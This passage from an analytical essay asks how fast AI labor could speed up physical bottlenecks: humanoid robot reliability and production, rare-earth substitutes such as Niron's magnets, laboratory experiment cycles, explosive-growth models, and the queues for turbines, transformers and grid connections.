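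Some robots are already faster than people at a single job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that one cut the time to tap holes in seat-belt parts from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. Another completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics factory without an error, according to its maker. But the head of Aitu, a company whose robots handle fabric, told Xinhua that humanoids are "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement". One reason is that the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If a job has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 98 percent of the time, it will complete the whole job without an error only about two times in three.

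Success rates fall further in unfamiliar surroundings. Figure, an American robot maker, tested its humanoids in 30 homes where they had never trained. The robots completed 56 percent of trials of household tasks such as making beds and folding towels, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most of the results below come from the companies themselves.

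| Task | Conditions | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins | 24 hours without human help | 99.4% | Rivière and Denain |
| Loading bearing parts | One factory, after training there | over 98% | City News Service |
| Separating pieces of fabric | One product category and one fabric | 97% | Xinhua |
| Folding jeans and similar items | At least ten times slower than a person | 75% | Rivière and Denain |
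| Household tasks | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | Market Business News |
| Difficult tasks such as turning a key | Trained on that task | about 52% | Rivière and Denain |

Simulations show the same drop. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, reports that its developers' control model succeeded 53.9 percent of the time under familiar conditions and 34.3 percent when the conditions changed. A building site changes every day, so results from unfamiliar places are a better guide to how robot electricians would perform than those from the bearing factory.

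The factory results also allow a check on Forethought's payback estimate. At Leju's speed, a robot running day and night would do the work of about 1.2 people instead of six. That work would be worth $48,000 a year at American wages, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years. But robots are getting cheaper. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* gives sales figures from the market research firm IDC that work out to about $30,000 per humanoid in the first half of 2026. At that price, a robot would pay for itself in seven or eight months.

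It is also an assumption that robots will run day and night. BMW's trial of a Figure robot in South Carolina lasted about ten months. The robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, an average of about four hours a day, which is less than a full-time worker works. It performed only one operation, in an area that BMW had prepared for it. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech news report, says that nobody has yet publicly documented that humanoids on a factory line pay for themselves.

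### Whether an AI that does remote work could run a robot

There is a simple argument that AI will solve the problem of controlling robots once it can do all remote work. A person with a camera feed and a pair of controllers can operate a robot from another city, so operating robots is a remote job, and an AI that can do every remote job can do it too. The company 1X already sells a home robot whose owners can book a human expert to operate it remotely for tasks it can't manage alone.

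The argument is true by definition, which limits its use. An AI might write software, design parts and manage projects long before it could guide a robot's gripper, and most people would say it could already do nearly all cognitive work. A remote operator also usually has less sense of touch than someone on site, so an AI that matched the operator might still fall short of an electrician.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether four leading AI models, which are good at office work, are also good at running simulated robots. Each model saw camera images and the robot's position and chose where the gripper should go, and software turned that choice into joint movements. The scores give partial credit for completed steps. On tasks that mainly involved picking up the right object, the models scored 86 to 99 percent. On a wider range of manual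 work, such as pouring, scooping and sorting, they scored 39 to 47 percent, while the best specialised robot programs scored 63 to 66 percent. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls.

The models were also very slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 32 minutes per task over ten tasks, nearly all of which only required picking something up. In a few trials on a real robot, it stacked blocks and, once it had depth sensors, folded a towel, but it could not finish folding a more complicated garment. In simulation, it failed to line up an Ethernet cable with its port, which is a bad sign for electrical work.

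*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined how Astra's individual movements fail across 12 benchmarks. Astra stated what each movement was meant to do, and a second copy of the model judged from camera images whether it had worked. Only 0.2 percent of failures came from acting on the wrong object or category, or in the wrong order. Most often Astra failed to grasp the object, usually because the gripper was slightly too high, too low or too far to one side as it closed. Astra later recovered from 57.7 percent of its failures, but from only about a third of those where it had to line up two parts precisely. On a test set, Astra's judgments of what caused a failure agreed with people's labels about 80 percent of the time, and more than 90 percent after the people reviewed the disagreements.

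Du and colleagues also found Astra well ahead of specialised robot programs, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. The difference lies in the training. Du and colleagues gave none of the programs any practice on the tasks, while the programs that beat Astra in Huang and colleagues' test kept whatever training their developers had given them. General models seem to do better than specialised ones on new tasks, but worse on tasks the specialised ones have practised. The remote-work argument therefore holds up well for understanding a job but, so far, poorly for precise movement and speed.

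A general model can plan the job and leave the gripper's movements to a faster specialised program. Figure already uses OpenAI's models to help its robots keep track of their progress. AI researchers could also improve the specialised programs, as Aschenbrenner expects. Training on Figure's dataset of human behaviour, for example, raised one model's completion rate in household trials from 9 percent to 56 percent.

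It is unclear how quickly AI researchers could close the remaining gap. Bayesian Investor estimates around 2030, but City News Service reports that humanoids will need at least another eight years before they can do wiring, welding, painting and polishing in car factories. That forecast seems to assume ordinary progress, so the pace could be faster with abundant AI labor. However, one year of strong benchmark results isn't enough to establish the 2030 date.

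### A model in which physical work takes 92 years

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, expects a far longer gap between cognitive and physical automation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines find it harder to see, walk and grasp, which people do without effort, than to do mathematics. Bara expresses it as a difference in the computation each kind of work needs. Let Q be the number of computing operations available per year, L the hours of human work per year, and α the operations needed to replace one hour. AI can take over all of that work once

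Q = αL

In Bara's example, L is a billion hours, and α is 10¹⁴ for cognitive work and 10²¹ for physical work. Computing power, Q, starts at 10²² and grows by about 22 percent a year. Cognitive work needs ten times the initial computing power, which takes 11.5 years to reach. Physical work needs a hundred million times the initial computing power, which takes 92.1 years. Between those two dates, workers earn half of all income, because physical work has a weight of one half.

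The growth rate looks much too low. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Even if spending on chips stayed flat, computing power would grow 41 percent a year, and physical work would take 53 years. Forethought also estimates that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, which lowers α. With both trends, physical work would take about 18 years.

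The bigger problem is Bara's starting value. The paper's introduction puts the world's AI computing power in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² per year, which is about 32 million times too low. Bara writes that the choice of units doesn't affect the comparisons, but it greatly changes the dates. Another assumption errs in the opposite direction, since a billion hours is only about a year's work for 500,000 people. The table shows the effect of each change.

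| Assumptions | Years until AI can do cognitive work | Years until AI can do physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's example | 11.5 | 92 |
| Computing power doubles every two years | 6.6 | 53 |
| Computing power doubles every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year | 2.2 | 18 |
| Bara's growth rate, with Q in operations per year | 0 | 6 |
| Bara's growth rate, with Q in operations per year and a billion workers of each kind | 0 | 44 |
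| All the changes together | 0 | 8 |

The model's estimates range from 6 to 92 years, so it offers little support for 92. With consistent units, it also implies that AI could have done all cognitive work in 2025, which was plainly false. AI was limited by its skills as well as by computing power, and the model leaves skills out. The real wait could therefore be longer than 8 years, since robots might have enough chips but still lack the skill to grip objects correctly.

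Bara also considers a version in which some essential physical tasks would take infinite computation to automate, so people would have to do them forever. That would be a lasting limit. But human bodies do all of these tasks on about 100 watts, and it is hard to see what law of physics would permanently prevent machines from doing them.

### Making enough robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that the control problem is solved and humanoids can suddenly do most manual work, and ask how quickly manufacturers could supply them. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output has doubled every six months since 2022. They don't trust that trend to continue, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

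Output has kept growing since then. IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. City News Service reports that Chinese shipments should rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. The Chinese figure for 2025 is higher than Epoch's for the whole world, so the sources must count differently. Investors still act as if demand has limits. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, has shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of listings by humanoid makers.

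Factories are the first constraint on a rapid increase in robot production. Denain and Rivière think a new factory could realistically be built in China in 6 to 9 months if funding were not a limit, although 10 to 12 months is usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months, so conversion would help the West most. To make ten million humanoids a year, the world would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, equivalent to 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Some 40,000 people could build these factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. These numbers are small enough that a general shortage of workers probably wouldn't delay the first wave of robot factories.

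Precision reducers are the scarcest component, far scarcer than cameras, batteries or wiring. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that makes the motor's rotation slower and stronger, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The robot that Denain and Rivière use as their standard needs two types of reducer, six planetary and four cycloidal. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, each enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers or more, which would cut the limit to about 170,000.

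Reducer makers can expand because they work to tolerances of micrometres, compared with nanometres for computer chips, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

They then suppose that demand takes off at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year, and estimate the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on schedule. For production to exceed 15 million, things would have to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simple hands. Applying the growth rates of past production surges, mostly from wartime, gives a higher range of 10 to 30 million. They prefer the lower figures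 because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build other robots. They expect such robots to speed things up only after the first few waves of production, when there are enough of them to make a difference. Both choices matter a great deal to the claim about AI labor. The resulting ranges describe what people could do if robots suddenly became useful, and AI labor would improve on them to the extent that it shortens the steps involved.

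Even the human-run ranges imply fast growth. Going from 200,000 robots a year to 10 million in three years requires output to double about every six and a half months, faster than in Forethought's self-reproducing factories. The robot industry can grow this fast while it is tiny because it can take machinery, steel and factory space from larger industries. Once it is large, it can grow only as fast as the industries that supply it.

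Ten million robots a year is also small compared with the number of people who do physical work. Suppose a billion people do such work, and robot production starts at ten million a year and doubles every year. If each robot does the work of six people, as Forethought assumes, robots could replace all the workers in the fifth year. If each does the work of 1.2 people, as Leju's robots would if they ran day and night, robots could replace them all in the seventh. Making each robot five times as productive saves just over two years, so it matters more whether production can keep doubling.

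### Where AI labor saves time

AI labor could save the most time in adapting robots to each job. At the bearing factory, Leju's robots practised about 15,000 grasps before they could hold parts steadily, while engineers kept adjusting the grip and the software. If a practice grasp took as long as loading a part does now, all 15,000 would take one robot about 160 hours, or 15 robots about 11 hours. Most of the delay must therefore have come from engineering work between attempts, and AI labor could do much of that work. Robots would still need some practice in the real factory, because oil stains, changing light and passing workers cause failures that a laboratory doesn't reproduce.

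AI labor could also plan factories, design production lines and train the people who work on them. The gap between China and the West gives a rough idea of how much time that could save. Chinese firms can build a factory in six to nine months, while Western firms take two years because of things like planning, coordination and permits. AI labor could shorten some of those steps, but it would have a harder time getting below six months, because workers have to put up the building, install precision machines and test them until they produce good parts. Forethought notes that doubling the robot population in five months would mean building factories in weeks, probably with technology that doesn't exist yet.

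Better forecasting might save more time. In Epoch's scenario, construction starts only after demand takes off. Investors who were confident that AI would soon solve robot control could start building factories a year earlier and have them ready when the software was. They would risk owning a lot of empty factories if the software came late.

More planning does little to increase the supply of reducers. Reducer makers need machines that cut and grind gears very accurately, and other factories have to make those machines first. Each new plant also has to run for a while before its parts are consistently good. AI labor may help most quickly by designing robots that need fewer reducers. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has already used better software to do precise work with simple grippers instead of complicated hands.

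## Research that finds substitutes for scarce inputs

When an input becomes expensive, designs that use less of it, such as a robot with fewer reducers, become more valuable, so firms often pay for research into them. An input that nobody can replace this year may therefore be replaceable in ten years. Economists call this response directed technical change and have studied it for inputs including cotton, fossil fuels and rare earths.

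*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that steer research. The price effect draws research toward scarce inputs because they are expensive. The market size effect draws it toward abundant inputs because an invention that improves a widely used input has more buyers. The strength of each effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between the inputs.

The reward for finding a substitute is greatest where substitutes are hardest to find today. Suppose a car maker spends $100 per motor on a rare metal and the metal's price rises tenfold. If nothing else will do the job, it now spends $1,000 per motor, and a design that needs half as much metal saves $500 instead of $50. If another metal works almost as well, the car maker switches, and the new design is worth little. Even a large reward may not produce a substitute, however, for inputs that are hard to replace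 because their chemistry is unusual.

### Energy after the oil shocks

The oil shocks of the 1970s make it possible to measure how substitution changes over time. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, study how the US economy has used oil, coal and natural gas since 1949. They combine capital and labor into one input, X, and treat fossil energy, E, as the other:

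Y = ((1 − γ)(aX)^ρ + γ(bE)^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is how productively the economy uses capital and labor, b is how productively it uses energy, and γ is the weight on energy, set at 0.05.

Energy's share of US output followed its price closely, rising sharply with the first oil shock and falling after 1981. If firms could easily use less energy when its price rose, their spending on it would have risen by less than the price, so this pattern implies a σ near zero in the short run. The two estimates of σ for substitution within a year are 0.054 and 0.005.

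With σ that low, b is almost the same as output per unit of energy. It grew by only 0.1 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, and then by 2.54 percent a year until 2009. Hassler and colleagues find a similar, somewhat weaker acceleration within manufacturing, so a shift from manufacturing to services, which may need less energy, might explain some of the change but not all of it. They also note that expensive oil could have encouraged that shift.

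Over time, this kind of research makes energy easier to replace. In the simplest version of their model, the long-run σ is exactly 1. They also cite a climate-policy model that uses a σ of 0.4 for ten-year periods. The table shows what these values would mean if the energy supply stayed fixed while everything else grew tenfold.

| σ | Time to adjust | Output, as a multiple of its original level |
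|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | one year | 1.06 |
| 0.4 | ten years | 5.4 |
| 1 | long run | 8.9 |

A shortage that blocks nearly all growth within a year might therefore limit growth only a little in the long run. But the middle row is probably too optimistic for such a large change. At 2.54 percent a year, the pace that followed the oil shocks, energy productivity rises by less than 30 percent in ten years and takes 92 years to rise tenfold. For an economy to grow tenfold in a decade on a fixed supply of energy, AI labor would have to make energy productivity grow about ten times as fast.

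AI labor could plausibly raise the pace. Hassler and colleagues assume that total research is fixed, so more work on saving energy means less work on everything else. Consistent with this, the productivity of capital and labor in their data grew more slowly while energy productivity was growing quickly. With abundant AI labor, a firm could add researchers to one problem without taking them from another. But a more efficient engine saves fuel only after people buy it, and drivers replace their cars much more slowly than AI researchers could improve the designs.

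In the model, directed research keeps energy's share of income from eventually approaching 100 percent. Over the very long run, the share instead settles just below 7 percent, or around 14 percent if slower-moving trends are a better guide to how costly it is to save energy. Consumption still grows by about 1.9 percent a year. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2022), which models the whole world, also finds that substitution is difficult in the short run and much easier in the long run.

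### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny quantities, in magnets, lighting, catalysts and electronics. In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its limits on exporting them. World prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how industries in other countries responded. They used a language model to identify patents that improve technologies using rare earths, and found a surge outside China in inventions that used rare earths more efficiently or replaced them. As early as 2010, carmakers such as Toyota, Honda and Tesla were announcing work on products that contained less rare earth material or none.

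Industries that depended heavily on rare earths also did surprisingly well. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage than average had export growth 0.35 percentage points a year higher in 2010–2018 than in 2002–2009. In a model that Alfaro and colleagues fit to the data, these industries shrink relative to others if technology stays fixed, but expand if firms can direct research at the shortage. In the model, this research offsets the welfare losses that the restrictions would otherwise cause abroad.

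The problem was solved less completely in reality than in the model. China still does about 60 percent of the world's rare earth mining and 90 percent of the processing, and in April 2025 it imposed new restrictions on six rare earths and on rare earth magnets. Fifteen years after the first shock, foreign buyers still depended on China enough for it to use the same threat again. One reason may be that China relaxed its restrictions in 2015, after losing a World Trade Organization case, and this weakened the incentive to keep looking for substitutes. A dominant supplier can also weaken that incentive deliberately, by letting prices fall before a substitute reaches the market.

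### A magnet without rare earths

Niron Magnetics, an American company that makes magnets from iron and nitrogen, shows how long a substitute can take to get from laboratory to factory. Many electric motors, including those in cars and robots, use rare earth magnets, so a good replacement would relieve an important shortage.

Niron Magnetics began in 2014, and its rare earth-free magnet technology came out of research at the University of Minnesota. The company says it spent nearly a decade on research and development with the university and the US Department of Energy. By early 2024, it was aiming to reach annual production of 1,000 kilograms of magnets by the end of that year, according to Fastmarkets' *Niron Magnetics gets $25 million to develop rare earth-free magnet*.

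Niron Magnetics opened a pilot plant in October 2024 and chose a site for a full-scale factory in Sartell, Minnesota, the same month. The factory is supposed to make 1,500 tonnes a year, 1,500 times the earlier target. The company expected at the time to open it in 2026. Construction began in September 2025, and the opening has moved to early 2027, according to Argus Media's *Niron secures $150mn loan for RE-free magnet plant* (2026).

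Customers have to find out whether the magnets work in their products. A motor designer needs a magnet that is strong, stays strong when hot, and is consistent from batch to batch. Niron Magnetics has developed loudspeakers with the audio company FaitalPRO and is designing actuators, which turn electrical signals into movement, with the engineering company Moog for defense uses. In July 2026 it also agreed to supply the Japanese motor maker Aspina. Niron says its magnets are superior, but large orders from motor makers would be better evidence.

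The table gives a rough judgment of where AI labor could have saved time.

| Step | Niron's progress | What AI labor could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | University research, then nearly a decade of development | Choosing materials and experiments, analysing results | Making and measuring samples |
| Pilot production | Pilot plant opened in October 2024 | Designing the process, tracing faults | Running enough batches to find the faults |
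| Testing and qualification | Loudspeakers, actuators and motors with customers | Redesigning products around the new magnet, preparing test reports | Durability tests and customers' own trials |
| Factory | Site chosen in October 2024, opening planned for early 2027 | Planning the plant, ordering equipment | Construction, installation and raising output |

The company took about ten years to get from its founding to the pilot plant, and will take a little over two more to get to the factory. If AI labor had made the first period ten times shorter and left the second unchanged, the whole process would have taken about three and a half years instead of more than twelve. If half of the first period was physical work that AI could not speed up, the whole process would have taken about eight years.

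Raising money also takes time, because investors want to see results from a small plant before they pay for a big one. In August 2026 Niron obtained a $150 million loan from the Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community, a Dakota tribal government, and it has a conditional offer of up to another $150 million from the US Department of Defense. Niron is already choosing a site for a second factory with a capacity of 10,000 tonnes a year. Magnetics Magazine's *Niron Sets Path to Establish Manufacturing of Rare Earth-Free Magnets* gives 2029 as the planned date, but Argus Media reports that construction should begin only in 2028. Companies might be able to skip some of these stages if AI predictions became reliable enough for lenders to trust, but lenders would first need a record of accurate predictions.

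### What AI has done in laboratories so far

AI has made the most visible difference at the start of this process, when researchers decide what to make. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews studies of AI in research, including work by Agrawal and colleagues on how AI can rank molecules, materials and designs before anyone tests them. This ranking could greatly reduce the number of samples a laboratory has to make. For example, if one candidate in a thousand works, a laboratory has to make about a thousand samples to find it, but it needs only about fifty if one in fifty of the candidates that AI ranks highest works.

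Hao and colleagues (2026, summarized by Bazzichi and colleagues) looked at scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not. They also found that the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Some of the difference in output may be because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. Much work also remains between publishing a paper and making a product that people use.

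The narrowing could make substitutes harder to find. AI works best where researchers have already collected a lot of data, and there is probably little data on an entirely new kind of magnet. But AI can also open up neglected areas. AlphaFold2, an AI program, predicted the previously unknown shapes of many proteins. Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on those proteins then increased relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known.

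Studies from 2021 and 2024 found that AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and at firms that know the field well enough to reject false leads. These studies predate current AI models, which might need less help from experts. The studies also cover only discovery, not the trials and approval that follow.

The findings above mostly concern proposing candidate materials, deciding what to study and publishing results. Evidence that manufacturers have made, tested and adopted AI-designed materials would be much more relevant to the claim about AI labor.

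AI may also change the kind of research that firms choose to do. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms combine ideas from different fields, and combinations of more distant ideas are riskier but produce bigger advances. AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, but it also helps competitors, so each invention earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Under some conditions, firms therefore try more radical ideas as more of research is automated, but past a certain point they shift to small improvements. In Gans's models, by contrast, weak AI encourages small improvements and strong AI encourages novel work. There is little evidence yet for either prediction. If firms did shift to small improvements, a government that wanted a replacement for rare earths might have to pay for the research itself.

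### Whether experiments set the pace

One objection is that adding AI researchers doesn't shorten physical steps in an experiment, such as waiting for a furnace to cool. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this, saying that researchers might run out of experiments they can do in parallel. The usual reply is that simulation, parallel experiments and automated laboratories could ease this limit.

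Suppose a team develops a magnet in 20 rounds of experiments. Each round takes two weeks to plan and analyze, plus one 40-hour working week to make and measure samples. The finished magnet must then survive a 1,000-hour durability test, which takes about six weeks.

| Method | Time for the experiments | Time including the durability test |
|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 60 weeks | 66 weeks |
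| AI does the planning and analysis almost instantly | 20 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Machines also run the laboratory day and night | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Simulation also halves the number of rounds | 2.4 weeks | 8 weeks |

Altogether, the project becomes about eight times faster. AI labor without new equipment makes it only two and a half times faster, and automating the laboratory more than doubles the speed again. After that, the durability test takes up most of the time, so further improvements to the research make little difference.

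Parallel experiments would let the team test a hundred samples in each round instead of a few. The team might need fewer rounds because it would learn more from each one, but the rounds wouldn't be any shorter. It would also need more furnaces and measuring instruments, which other factories would have to build.

The durability test is harder to shorten. Engineers can heat a magnet to make it age faster, but they need to know how ageing at high temperature relates to ageing in normal use. A good simulation could predict that relationship if it had enough data from magnets that had aged normally, but nobody has that data yet for a new material. A loudspeaker buyer might accept a prediction anyway, since an error would do little harm, but an aircraft maker would probably insist on the full test.

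Like warehouses, laboratories use standard containers, such as trays and bottles, that robots could handle all night. People would still need to do tasks that change with every experiment, such as repairing an instrument or setting up an unfamiliar one, until robots became more skilled. Automated laboratories should therefore arrive sooner for repetitive work, such as testing molecules, than for building new kinds of machines.

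### When progress in one field speeds up another

Better AI software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one research sector help research in others in this way. In this model, unlike Jones and Tonetti's, technology can advance at different speeds in different fields.

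Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. Discoveries in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of making discoveries.

A simplified version with only two sectors, AI software and chips, shows what determines the outcome. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of chips. If the number of chips is fixed, the amount of AI labor is proportional to S × H. AI does a share f of the research tasks in each sector, people do the rest, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. With σ = 1 between research tasks, the growth rates are

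growth of S = c × (S × H)^f_S / S^β_S

growth of H = d × (S × H)^f_H / H^β_H

where c and d are constants. Growth in both sectors accelerates without limit if

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

Suppose AI does all the software research (f_S = 1) and β_S is 1.25. The software sector then contributes 0.8, which is not enough for explosive growth. If AI also does 5 percent of chip research and β_H is 0.2, chips add 0.25, and the total of 1.05 is enough. A small amount of automation can matter this much only where discoveries get harder slowly. If β_H were 3, the value that Jones and Tonetti's choice of ϕ implies for technology in general, chips would add less than 0.02.

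The other loop, in which output funds research, makes explosive growth easier to reach. If firms spend a fixed share of output on chips, and 1 percent more AI labor raises output by θ percent, the total has to exceed only 1 − θ. With θ = 0.25 the threshold is 0.75, and software research would be enough even without the 5 percent.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in the other sectors. Within six years, growth reaches a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite values. This can happen so early because growth starts fast and feeds on itself. If software quality begins by doubling every year, and each 1 percent improvement raises its growth rate by 0.25 percent, the equation for software alone reaches infinity in 5.8 years. After five years, software would be about 3,000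 times better, compared with 32 times if it had kept doubling once a year. If each 1 percent improvement raised the growth rate by only 0.1 percent, reaching infinity would take 14 years. Nobody knows the strength of this feedback well enough to tell which case is right.

Bottlenecks between research tasks could greatly change the result. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1 and AI automates 5 percent of tasks in sectors other than software, a millionfold increase in AI labor doubles research effort in those sectors. If σ is 0.3, even an infinite increase would raise it by less than 8 percent, assuming all the displaced researchers moved to the remaining tasks. So if automation outside software stayed at 5 percent, research on magnets, motors and chips would continue at roughly its old pace while software advanced much faster.

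According to Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The weak-links model gives a rough idea of how fast that is. When AI labor is unlimited and σ is 0.3, halving the share of research tasks that people do raises the maximum research effort about 2.7-fold, provided the displaced researchers move to the remaining tasks. If discoveries become twice as hard each time technology doubles (β = 1), research effort must also double to keep growth steady, which requires the human share of tasks to fall by 38 percent with each doubling. If the share falls faster than that, growth accelerates. With β = 3, the share would have to fall by 77 percent each time to keep growth steady.

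Whether automation could keep up this pace depends mostly on physical research, since AI can already do much of the research work done at a computer. Automated laboratories would reduce the share of tasks that humans do, but they could not eliminate the time spent waiting for physical processes to finish. If each new generation of chips needs a new factory that takes a year to build, and is at most twice as good as the last, chip quality can at most double each year. Even unlimited AI labor would not produce a singularity in chip quality under those conditions, but doubling every year would still be twice as fast as Forethought's estimate of current progress in computing power per dollar.

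## Building energy supply faster

A large data center needs far more electricity than a typical factory. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives power demand of 200 megawatts for the first phase of TSMC's chip plant in Arizona and 115 megawatts for the largest American battery factories. The Stargate data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts at its peak, six times as much as the first phase of the chip plant. Electricity could therefore limit the supply of AI labor before it limits the factories that AI labor would build.

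The world as a whole has enough electricity for AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose estimates are the most widely used, projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Averaged over the year, that is an increase from 55 to 108 gigawatts. Data centers would then use about 3 percent of the world's electricity, up from 1.5 percent, and slightly more than Japan uses today. Their use grew by 17 percent in 2025, compared with 3 percent for all electricity, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

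Some forecasts are much higher than the IEA's. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, projects that the data center capacity added each year in the United States will rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 gigawatts in 2030. Data centers do not always run at full capacity, but that explains only part of the gap between the two forecasts. If SemiAnalysis is right, the United States would add more capacity in one year than the IEA expects average use to grow worldwide in five years.

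### Ordering turbines and transformers

Suppose a developer decided at the end of 2026 to build a one-gigawatt gas power plant in the United States. The developer would need permits, turbines, transformers, a grid connection, and a site near a gas pipeline and a power line. The developer could work on getting many of these at the same time, so the slowest one would largely determine when the plant opens.

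Gas turbines are one of the slowest parts of a new power plant to obtain. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the wait at three to four years, up from about 18 months in the past. A Mitsubishi Power executive quoted in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) puts it at five years, and says annual demand has passed 100 gigawatts, three times its level before the pandemic. GE Vernova (2026), the American turbine maker, says customers often put down 20 to 25 percent of the price to reserve a place in the queue before they have hired a construction firm or arranged a fuel supply.

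*GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that GE Vernova's orders and reservations for gas turbines had reached 116 gigawatts by July, when the company was already taking reservations for 2031. By the end of September, the total was 122 gigawatts. Jaffe (2026) puts Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines at 35.

The wait for turbines depends on how fast factories can make them. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova was on track to produce 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by the third quarter of 2026, and aims for 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At 20 gigawatts a year, it would need about six years to fill its 122 gigawatts of orders. If it expands steadily as planned, it would finish them around the middle of 2031.

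An increase from 20 to 30 gigawatts over four years is only about 11 percent a year, which is slow for a company with such a long queue. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that the company sees no need for more investment to meet current demand, though it does not rule out going above 30 gigawatts. New machines in its factories also take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output. Even if AI labor designed its factories for free, a turbine maker that expanded faster would risk leaving them idle if the AI boom ended.

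GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, argues that turbines often don't hold projects up. According to Industrial Info, he told investors that finding a construction firm, getting permits and securing fuel can matter more, and that many customers chose delivery in 2030 over 2029 because of their construction schedules. Strazik has an obvious interest in playing down the turbine shortage, but his account suggests that faster turbine production alone would not speed up every project.

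The plant also needs a step-up transformer, which raises the voltage of its electricity so that power lines can carry it over long distances. The average wait for transformers rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. In the second quarter of 2025, it was 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for step-up transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. For the largest units, pv magazine (2026) cites waits of up to four years.

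Power Magazine reports that demand for step-up transformers has grown 274 percent since 2019 and that prices of power transformers have risen 77 percent. Besiroglu expects incentives like this to draw effort toward a bottleneck. Manufacturers have responded by investing in new capacity, but after several years of high prices, waits are still longer than they were in 2021.

### Connecting to the grid and starting up

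Before a power plant can connect, the grid operator models how it would affect the flow of electricity at times of peak demand. If the plant would overload a line or substation, the operator estimates the cost of upgrading it. If the developer then decides to go on, the operator works out the physical connection and gives another estimate. The two sides sign an agreement, and the local utility starts on the upgrades.

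According to Works in Progress, the median wait for a grid connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the paperwork and studies alone took a median of 34 months. Much of this time goes on projects that nobody builds. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000, often because they were only looking for a cheap place to connect. Each withdrawal can force the grid operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue, since those studies assumed upgrades that will no longer happen.

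Building a gas plant and getting it ready used to take about two years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues now estimate that it takes at least four years, and four to six for a combined-cycle plant, which uses the waste heat from its gas turbines to make more electricity. They expect the United States to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas power a year in 2026 and 2027, because satellite images show too few plants far enough along to add more.

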